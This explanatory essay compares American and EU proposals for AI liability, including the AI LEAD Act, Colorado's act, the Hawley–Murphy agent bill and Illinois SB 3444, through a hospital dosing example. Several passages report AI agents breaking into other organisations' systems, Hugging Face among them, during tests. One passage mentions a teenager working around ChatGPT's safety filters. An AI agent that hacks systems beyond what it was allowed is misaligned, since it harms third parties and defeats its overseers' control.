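The testing item is the only one that names just the developer, so it is the closest thing in the bill to a core duty. It covers tests of the model's capacity to cause serious harm, attacks on the model by sufficiently independent testers, and safety tests for any high-risk field, presumably including medicine, in which the developer can foresee the model being used. The developer could pay an outside laboratory to do this work, but careless testing would still count towards a finding that the developer's product was defective.

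The bill also requires a developer to keep its test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If it cannot produce them, the court may assume that they would have counted against the developer.

The AI LEAD Act lets an injured person sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, and strict liability for a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. Strict liability applies even if the developer took all possible care or the victim never bought anything from it. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or owns an AI system, not only frontier models, so the software firm would probably be a developer of the dosing assistant, alongside the company that trained the model.

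Some of the patient's old difficulties would remain under the AI LEAD Act. To show that a design was defective, the patient would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, which for a large model would require expensive experts. A court could drop this requirement if the design was manifestly unreasonable. It could also infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one.

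In the EU, software is a product under Article 4 of the Directive, and Article 8(1) makes two companies liable in a case like the patient's. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for it, including any defective component that it built in. The manufacturer of the component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. On a natural reading, the software firm would be liable for the assistant and the developer for the model inside it, and neither could avoid liability by showing that it had been careful.

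The developer could still defend itself under Article 11 by proving that the fault lay in the assistant's design or in instructions from the software firm, or that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The second defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, because their makers often do not know why a model gives a particular answer. But a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court will presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to comply.

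### When several firms are liable, or one is missing

Under section 6 of the model bill, the developer, any distributor and any deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm are jointly and severally liable. In the earlier $1 million example, a developer that had paid the patient in full could reclaim $500,000 from the software firm and $300,000 from the hospital, leaving it to bear its own $200,000 share. To set the shares, a court would consider each defendant's causal role and how much it knew about the model's risks.

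If the software firm is bankrupt, whichever defendant the patient chose to collect from must cover the firm's $500,000 share. If that defendant is the hospital, it would pay $1 million and recover only $200,000 from the developer. The bill therefore protects the patient better than it protects the deployers it is supposed to help.

The AI LEAD Act gives more protection to a hospital that has used the product as intended. If the hospital asks, a court must dismiss it from the case as long as the developer is before the court and can pay. The patient could presumably still sue the hospital for ordinary malpractice, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

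The position reverses if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach. Under section 302, the hospital can then be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been, even if the hospital did nothing wrong. It may try to recover the money from the developer, but the same obstacles that kept the developer out of the case would make that difficult. This is a serious risk for a hospital that runs an open model from a foreign laboratory. Another part of the bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive court papers. That would make them easier to sue, but it would not guarantee that they have assets to collect.

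Under the Directive, an injured person who cannot easily sue a manufacturer outside the EU can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases from a distributor or a fulfilment company that stored and dispatched the product. The Directive does not cover a hospital that only uses the product, so the patient would sue it under national negligence law.

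Article 12 of the Directive lets the injured person hold all the liable companies jointly and severally responsible, and Article 14 lets a company that has paid pursue the others. Under Article 13(1), if a defect in the model and the nurse's carelessness together caused the overdose, the developer must still compensate the patient in full, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital. A court may reduce the award only for the patient's own fault or that of someone for whom the patient is responsible.

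Neither American bill is this clear. The model bill makes firms jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that their conduct was a proximate cause, and the AI LEAD Act makes them jointly and severally liable for "the portion of harm" each one caused. A defendant could argue that both phrases limit its liability to its own share, which would be proportionate liability. The model bill's contribution clause counts against that reading, because a firm that had paid only its own share would have nothing to reclaim.

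### What a contract could still do

All three texts stop a developer from using a contract to defeat the injured person's claim. Article 15 of the Directive bars both contract terms and national law from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person. Section 9(c) of the model bill voids any term that waives or limits a claim under the bill or fixes where the claimant must sue. Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act makes waivers unenforceable, along with terms that "unreasonably" limit liability, so a court might uphold a limit it considered reasonable.

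These clauses change little for the patient on the ward, who never signed anything that could be used against them. They matter more to people who use a chatbot directly and have clicked to accept its terms, which often send disputes to private arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements, so it would probably weaken section 9(c) in any state that adopted the model bill. A federal law would have an advantage here because Congress can make exceptions to its own statute.

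The three texts differ on whether one business can make another carry the cost. Lord Blackburn's traditional rule lets someone with a non-delegable duty bargain for an indemnity, and the Directive largely preserves that freedom. Article 15 protects only the injured person, so recourse between companies depends on national law and on what they have agreed.

The Directive's one special rule on such agreements protects small suppliers. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product cannot recover from that company if the manufacturer has agreed to waive that right. The rule would not help the software firm in the dosing example, because the component's supplier is the much larger company.

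Section 6(d) of the model bill departs from the traditional rule by voiding any term that requires a firm in the supply chain to indemnify or defend a frontier developer against liability under the bill, even if the firms agreed to it after the harm. In the $1 million example, a full indemnity from the software firm would have shifted the developer's remaining $200,000 of liability to that firm. Under section 6(d), the developer has to pay that sum itself. A developer could still promise to cover its customers' liability.

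The Future of Life Institute (2026), in its summary of the bill, presents the ban in section 6(d) as protection for small and medium-sized firms against "predatory contracts", but the ban applies to firms of any size. An international bank with excellent lawyers could not indemnify a developer in return for a lower price, even if both wanted the deal. Unequal bargaining power cannot justify the ban in that case. The incentive argument might, because the developer would lose the same reason to take care whether the indemnity came from a bank or a start-up.

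The ban would also be easier to get around than it looks. It covers only liability "arising under this Act", and the bill leaves ordinary negligence claims in place, so a developer that lost a negligence case might still enforce an indemnity for it. The bill also doesn't address insurance. An insurer is not part of the supply chain, so the developer could insure itself, and it might require customers to buy policies that cover the developer too. It could also raise its prices, but that would spread the expected cost over all its customers instead of leaving it with the one that had an accident.

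The AI LEAD Act falls between the Directive and the model bill. A hospital held liable in place of an absent developer has a right to seek repayment, and the ban on waivers would prevent the developer from making the hospital sign that right away. But the bill does not expressly ban a deployer's promise to reimburse the developer, and the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, does not mention such a ban. The software firm could argue that such a promise unreasonably limits the developer's liability. The developer would reply that it remains fully liable to the patient and is only being reimbursed, and it has the better argument on the traditional understanding of indemnities.

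### The gaps in the Directive and the dispute in Strasbourg

The Directive's protection is strong but narrow. It covers only damage suffered by natural persons, although an insurer that has paid them can take over the claim. Article 6 limits that damage to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work; and the loss of data not used for work. If an AI agent loses someone's savings in a bad trade, or a model wrongly rejects their job application, they would need to find a claim elsewhere in national law. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that gives away model weights as part of its business might not qualify.

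These limits became a political issue in Europe after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As a company, it could not have used the Directive even if the new rules had already applied. A model still in testing may also fall outside the rules because its maker has not yet put it on the market or into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of the European Parliament see such gaps, which leave both the public and businesses exposed when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

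The parties that support Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, split over AI liability in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. She compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger, who everyone expects to pay if the charger explodes.

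Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. This argument against more regulation has some force, since parts of the Act have not yet taken effect. But it does not resolve the complaint about compensation, because fines under the Act do not go to the people who were hurt.

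### The CLAIM Act

Developer liability has support from both parties in Washington, though supporters disagree about whether it requires a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. The legal experts in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) are less confident, because there are few precedents on who pays when an agent misbehaves or how careful its developer has to be.

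On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (Targeted News Service), which would partly address this. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc says it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

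Making developers strictly liable would not by itself stop them from passing the cost on by contract. If the CLAIM Act became law without a clause on indemnities, a developer could be strictly liable to an injured stranger and then recover the whole sum from its customer under an indemnity. The stranger would be no worse off, provided the developer could pay. But the customer would carry a larger risk than before, because the developer would now lose cases it could once have won by showing it had been careful.

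Banning indemnities would keep more of that risk with the developer, but it might also change which customers the developer is willing to supply. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that was liable for harm caused by a small firm's dosing assistant, and could not share the risk with the firm by contract, might prefer to build the assistant itself.

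## The view that responsibility should be divided by control and fault

Supporters of this view would divide liability after each accident according to what the developer, the software firm, the hospital and the nurse each controlled and where each fell short. Their opponents want to assign certain duties to the developer in advance.

### What the deployer decides

Suppose two hospitals buy the same dosing assistant. It gets one dose in 1,000 badly wrong, and each hospital uses it for 500 doses a day. One hospital lets the assistant send its figure straight to the infusion pump. The other has a pharmacist approve every dose, and the pharmacist catches nine errors in ten. The first hospital will give a dangerous dose about every two days, and the second about every 20 days. In this invented example, the tenfold difference comes entirely from how the hospitals chose to use the assistant, which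 the developer may never learn. It seems wrong to hold the developer responsible for that choice.

Deployers have even more to decide when the product is an AI agent, which carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. They choose which systems the agent can enter, whether it can spend money and when it must stop for approval. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose how to reach the goal. The developer's training still affects how the agent uses that freedom, including whether it tries to get around a restriction.

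Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that accountability is coherent only if the same party has both knowledge and control, which are often split between firms when the product is an agent. For regulated businesses such as banks, Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm, but keep the business using the AI primarily responsible. If the same approach applied on the ward, the hospital would have primary responsibility and the developer secondary responsibility.

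### Kolt's two criteria

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) proposes a simpler test based on how able each actor was to prevent the harm and what resources each has to remedy it. The ability to prevent harm depends on access to information, such as safety test results, and on the power to change the agent's design or operation.

Kolt prefers this to a test based mainly on culpability, because the companies that design and operate an agent could all blame the agent's autonomy. Ordinary agency law could make things worse. It ties a principal's liability to how much control the principal exercises over its agent, so a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI less. Kolt's first criterion removes that incentive because it is based on what a company was able to do, whatever it chose to do.

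In the dosing case, the developer ranks high on both criteria. The hospital could have kept its second check at little cost, and it probably has insurance. The criteria conflict for the software firm, which was best placed to test the assistant on real dosing questions but is least able to pay. Kolt does not rank the two criteria, and the second, ability to pay, has nothing to do with fault. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still be the most able to pay. Anyone who wants to divide liability strictly by fault can use only the first criterion to set the shares, and needs another measure, such as compulsory insurance, for a firm that can't pay its share.

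Kolt also considers how much care the law should require. Agency law requires more care from an agent with special skills, which suggests a higher standard for an AI agent built for medicine than for a general one doing the same work. But large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with less money and weaker safety work. Kahn warned that strict liability would do the opposite and push developers into their customers' lines of business. Both could be right, because Kahn was considering liability for whatever customers build, while Kolt was considering a higher standard only for specialised products.

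### When a maker can rely on others

American product law has long let some makers, such as suppliers of component parts, leave part of the safety work to someone else. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a component's supplier is liable for harm from the finished product only if a defect in the component caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration created the defect that caused the harm.

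The Teflon cases show how much this can matter. In the 1980s a small Texas company, Vitek, sold jaw implants that contained DuPont's Teflon. Many broke up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 and the patients sued DuPont, which had warned Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use. The courts generally ruled for DuPont, because Teflon was a safe material with many uses and DuPont had not designed the implant. Some suppliers nevertheless stopped selling to implant makers, and in 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials further protection. Protecting suppliers kept materials available but left many patients with a claim against a bankrupt company.

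A frontier developer could compare its model to Teflon, a general material that the software firm turned into a medical product. The comparison is weaker if the developer advertises the model for clinical work, because it can't then claim that medicine was the software firm's idea. The comparison would fail if the developer's engineers helped design the dosing system, although under the *Restatement*'s commentary, technical advice about a component is not enough by itself. The patient could also argue that a model that produces wrong numbers in confident language is a defective component. The developer would reply that this is a known limit of a general tool, which the firm building a dosing product should have allowed for in its design. There is no settled test for choosing between those two descriptions.

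Sometimes a maker must warn about a danger that arises only when someone adds another part. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, a 2019 case about navy equipment that needed asbestos parts, the U.S. Supreme Court imposed such a duty under maritime law. The duty applies if the product requires the added part, the maker knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and the maker has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

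The other rule comes from prescription drug law. A drug company usually meets its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor, whom lawyers call the learned intermediary. The doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risks and decides whether to prescribe. The rule concerns only warnings, so it does not excuse a contaminated batch. It also does not protect a company that has reason to know that no professional will be in a position to reduce the risk, as at a mass vaccination clinic where nobody assesses patients individually. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court added an exception for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients.

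A manufacturer can be liable even when an intermediary was also careless. In 2000, a Vermont clinic injected Diana Levine with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The drug entered an artery, and she lost her hand and forearm to gangrene. She settled with the clinic and then sued the manufacturer, Wyeth. The jury found that Wyeth's label was inadequate and that the clinic's actions had not broken the causal link. It awarded $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for the settlement. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2009, although the dissenting justices pointed out that the clinic had disregarded warnings already on the label.

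By analogy, a developer could rely on the hospital only after giving it a warning it could act on. If the developer warned that the model's errors are concentrated among children who weigh less than ten kilograms, the hospital could send those cases to a pharmacist. A nurse who was told only that the model "can make mistakes" would not know which doses to distrust. The developer would first have to run the tests that reveal the problem, then pass the warning through the software firm.

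### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado wrote a version of this position into law when Governor Jared Polis signed the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. Its liability rules apply only to claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws, so they would not help the patient who received the wrong dose.

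An employer might reject a 58-year-old job applicant because its ranking tool marks down long careers. If she sues under existing law, section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's act requires fault to be allocated between the developer and the deployer, here the employer, according to their relative fault. If she won $400,000 and the court put 60 per cent of the fault on the developer for building the tool that way and 40 per cent on the employer for ignoring complaints, the developer would owe $240,000 and the employer $160,000. The act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits, and Colorado generally limits each defendant in an injury case to its own share. If a court applied that limit to her claim and the developer was bankrupt, she would lose the developer's $240,000.

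The developer is liable under this section only if the employer used the tool in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for", and the tool materially influenced the decision. An employer that bought software to schedule interviews and used it to rank applicants could not hold the developer liable under this section. That is fair in such a case, but the developer writes the documentation and so has a large say in which uses count. The word "or" limits how far a developer could abuse this, because a sales pitch about hiring would count even if the manual ruled out that use.

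A frontier developer may not count as a "developer" under the act. The definition excludes the supplier of a component that another firm builds into a decision tool without the supplier's actual knowledge. Such a supplier would be legally safer if it didn't ask what its customers were building. The act also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for these decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids them. The developer writes that policy, so it can meet part of the test for exclusion through its own contract terms.

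The act is stricter about indemnities. It voids any term that covers a developer or deployer for damages resulting from its own acts or omissions in breach of the anti-discrimination laws. So the developer, liable for $240,000, and the employer, liable for $160,000, could not agree to cover each other's damages. The Future of Life Institute's model bill bans only indemnities that favour the developer. Colorado's act makes an exception for unintended uses, where the developer can still enforce an indemnity if it gave the deployer the documents the act requires, including a statement of the tool's known limitations. Both parties can still buy insurance.

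### The roles in the EU's AI Act

Colorado's rule divides damages after a lawsuit, while the EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance to the developer as model provider, the software firm as system provider and the hospital as deployer. The developer's duties have applied since August 2025.

Article 25 requires the software firm and the companies that supply components for its high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give, so that the firm can meet its obligations. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tools are general-purpose models.

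A company can also become the provider of a system, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by turning an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system but must still cooperate with the new one, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. As in Colorado, a sentence in the developer's terms can greatly affect its duties. If the company has only put its name on the system, Article 25 also lets the firms divide the obligations differently by contract.

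Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents immediately. In the dosing case, though, the hospital would report to the software firm as the system's provider, and the firm would still have to tell the developer.

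Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A dosing assistant would probably be a medical device, so the later date would apply.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. They want the law to cover both the developer and the user when an AI agent hacks into someone's computers. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which fits these cases badly because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, told its agents to break into Hugging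 Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not look to such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, thinks there is room to argue otherwise, because after several such break-ins companies can no longer say they did not know that their agents were capable of this.

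The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill sets a different test for each party. An agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would face the same liability if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

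The test for developers is easier for a prosecutor to satisfy than the test for operators. Frontier developers measure their models' hacking abilities before release, so they could seldom deny knowing about them, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. An operator that carelessly gave an agent its administrator passwords, without knowing that damage would follow, might escape liability. As reported, neither test depends on what the other party did, so a developer with poor safeguards could not defend itself by blaming a careless operator. Responsibility is shared, but the developer keeps a duty of its own.

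The bill's prospects are uncertain. Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### Duties that everyone leaves to someone else

Critics of sharing responsibility worry that when four parties owe the same duty, none of them may perform it. The developer expects the software firm to test doses, and the firm expects the developer to have tested the model's arithmetic. The hospital trusts the firm's conformity assessment, and the nurse trusts the hospital. Each assumption is reasonable, yet perhaps nobody has checked what the assistant recommends for a premature baby. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem" and cites a suggestion by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues that companies may create it strategically in AI supply chains.

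Supporters of dividing responsibility reply that the law can specify exactly what each party must do. Colorado's act, for example, entitles a rejected applicant to ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. It requires the reviewer to be trained for the job, to have the authority to override the decision, to consider the available evidence and not to default to the tool's output. An employer whose clerk just clicks "confirm" has failed in its own duty, whatever the developer did.

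This reply works well for tasks the drafters thought of, but less well for faults that arise only when one firm's component interacts with another's, because those faults may not be on anyone's list. A general duty of care could cover them. Colorado's 2024 law included one, requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but the new act does not carry that duty forward, as the law firm Krieg DeVault points out.

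Colorado's list is also incomplete, because the developer must disclose the tool's *known* limitations but does not have to look for any. A developer that never tested its ranking tool for age bias would have less to disclose than one that did, and it could still satisfy the act's documentation rules and keep its right to an indemnity for unintended uses. A court might later find it at fault for not testing, but only if a rejected applicant sued and could show what the tests would have found. The employer can run some of those tests by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in age, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. A list meant to prevent the harm would therefore have to require the developer to investigate as well as disclose.

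## The view that those who deploy or misuse a model should answer for the harm

The same model can help a nurse with a dose, draft a lease or fix software, and its developer cannot know in advance who will use it for crime. Suppose a con man has it write a letter that claims to be from a grandson who needs bail money, and posts a thousand copies to pensioners. People who hold this view think he should answer for the fraud, just as he would if he had typed the letter himself, because he chose the lie and the victims. Similarly, they think a hospital should answer for a wrong dose because it decided to use a general-purpose tool in patient care.

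The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, took this view in December 2025 when it cancelled an order that had banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating customer reviews. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Commission now objected that the order condemned a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

Supporters also worry that liability would keep useful models off the market. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights for free. A million people each gain $100 from it, and one uses it for a fraud that costs his victims $20 million. The public is $80 million better off, but a company that has to pay for the fraud loses $20 million and receives none of the benefit. It would probably choose not to publish the weights. The argument is strongest for open weights, because their publisher cannot raise prices or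 cut off a customer. But it assumes the company could not have prevented the fraud. If a $1 million safeguard would have stopped it, the public would have been better off with the safeguard.

Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, slightly overstates the law in calling it well established that companies are not liable for what third parties do with products they legally market. A third party's crime often breaks the causal link between a company's carelessness and an injury, but under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* it does not if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. Developers test whether their models will help someone make a nerve agent because they expect that someone may ask, so a developer that skipped the test would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen the request.

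### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published three pages of recommendations for a national AI law. *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) quotes one of them, that states should not be able to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The recommendations would also stop states from regulating AI development, or from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

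The framework is a request to Congress and has no legal force by itself. Proskauer doubts that such sweeping limits on the states could pass, because in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The framework is meant for cases like the con man's letter. It fits the dosing case badly, because a nurse who asks an honest question does nothing unlawful. If the hospital had carelessly dropped its second check, the developer might argue that negligence is unlawful too, but that would be a very broad reading of the word. It is also unclear whether "penalize" covers only fines or also damages that an injured person wins in court. Tran reads the proposal as a limit on liability, and Proskauer calls it "something like a liability shield".

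States could still enforce "laws of general applicability" against developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Kraus points out that lawyers sometimes use this phrase for laws that do not single out a particular field. On that reading, an ordinary negligence claim would survive, but a state law written for AI might not. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, which makes frontier developers liable as manufacturers, would be at risk when the harm resulted from a user's crime.

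People hurt by chatbots may have little success under the general law that remains. According to Just Security, developers sued over suicides and violence have argued that a chatbot is a service, so product liability does not apply, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy or clinical advice. If courts accept both arguments, the framework's exception will preserve very little.

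Tran asks where a developer's design ends and a user's conduct begins. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis, and a company without one has broken its own duty regardless of what any user did. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapt safeguards to their behaviour is easier to challenge as a penalty for what users do, and Tran expects states to write narrower laws to avoid that challenge. Laws requiring testing before release would also be open to challenge, because testing is arguably part of AI development, which the framework would also bar states from regulating. Together, the restrictions on penalising developers for users' conduct and on regulating AI development could block most of the safety duties that a state might want to impose on a developer.

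### Internet platforms and gun makers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the platform. The protection does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property or sex trafficking.

Section 230 protects a company only when somebody else wrote the words. A chatbot's user supplies a prompt, but the model composes the answer. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it, which could well include the developer. Tran wrote in April 2026 that no company had seriously raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely connected him to an embezzlement scheme, OpenAI won under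 ordinary defamation law and did not invoke Section 230. Tran suspects that AI companies would rather leave the question open than risk a ruling against them.

The framework avoids this difficulty because its test is who broke the law, regardless of who wrote the words. Section 230 might not protect a developer whose model wrote the con man's letter, but the developer would have a good claim to protection under the White House's framework.

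Gun law is a closer comparison because it protects manufacturers. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil claims against gun makers and sellers over the criminal misuse of their guns. In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the act to unanimously reject Mexico's lawsuit against Smith & Wesson and a wholesaler over guns that reached drug cartels.

That act has exceptions that the framework's single sentence lacks. A victim can sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously. A victim can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation led to the harm. The act also allows claims over defective guns, unless the shooting was a deliberate crime.

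A supporter of the framework could fairly say that the developer of a language model deserves at least as much protection as a rifle maker, since nearly all uses of the model are harmless. But a developer that offers API access can refuse a request, while a gun maker cannot see who is firing its guns or stop a shot. The comparison works better for open-weight models, although even then the developer decided before release whether to train the model to refuse some requests.

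### Illinois's Senate Bill 3444

One American bill would have turned this view into a detailed liability shield for frontier developers. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* in the Illinois General Assembly as Senate Bill 3444 on 4 February 2026. It covers only "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

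A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and published a transparency report. The protocol would have to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security practices, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that described weak tests and then ran them would still be protected, even if a reasonable developer would have done far more. A developer would need neither document for a new model if it did not reasonably expect the model to differ much in abilities or risk from one it had already evaluated.

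Strangely, the threshold would leave a developer with ordinary liability if its model helped someone poison 99 people, but would shield the developer if there were 100 victims. Presumably the drafters feared a verdict large enough to ruin a company. The poisoner would still be liable, but would be very unlikely to have the money to compensate 100 families.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates, because developers would remain liable if they were reckless or if their model caused a smaller disaster. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90 per cent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). As he described it, the question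 left out the bill's conditions.

The bill never got a committee vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate repeatedly extended the bill's deadline and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Unless lawmakers revive it, it will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. Lawmakers instead passed a different bill with the support of AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. It became law in July and requires large developers to disclose risks, report safety incidents and undergo annual independent audits.

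### The administration's turn to liability

By the autumn, senior officials in Washington were arguing for developers to bear more liability. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress on 15 September 2026 that the government should be wary of AI leaders who ask for exemptions (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, he told the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, who thought that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", also said that safety was up to developers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

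On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the President's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Eastland reports that Trump also wanted the Justice Department to intervene if models got out of hand.

The framework is consistent with all this if it is read narrowly. It would protect developers from state penalties for someone else's unlawful conduct and leave general law in place. Bessent and Sacks were talking about what developers themselves build, and they too preferred existing law to new rules. When a developer's own agent breaks into a company during a test, there may be no third party whose conduct could excuse the developer.

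The two positions conflict when a criminal gets help from a poorly guarded model. Bessent's principle that creators answer for what they "build and generate" would make the developer liable for the con man's letter, since a model generated it, but a broad reading of the framework would excuse the developer. The framework also warned Congress against "open-ended liability" in its section on children, for fear of excessive litigation. This warning fits poorly with what Stanciuc describes as a preference for lawsuits over new rules.

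So the administration did change direction, though less sharply than the speeches suggest. It could hold both positions if the shield applied only to developers that had taken reasonable care, but the framework does not include that condition. Existing law may also disappoint Bessent. Besides the shortage of precedents, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do.

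### When the user has broken the terms of use

A developer can also try to move responsibility to users through its terms of use. The best-known attempt is in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had violated its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said the model had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it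 was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). According to Just Security, the suits against chatbot developers over suicides are still pending.

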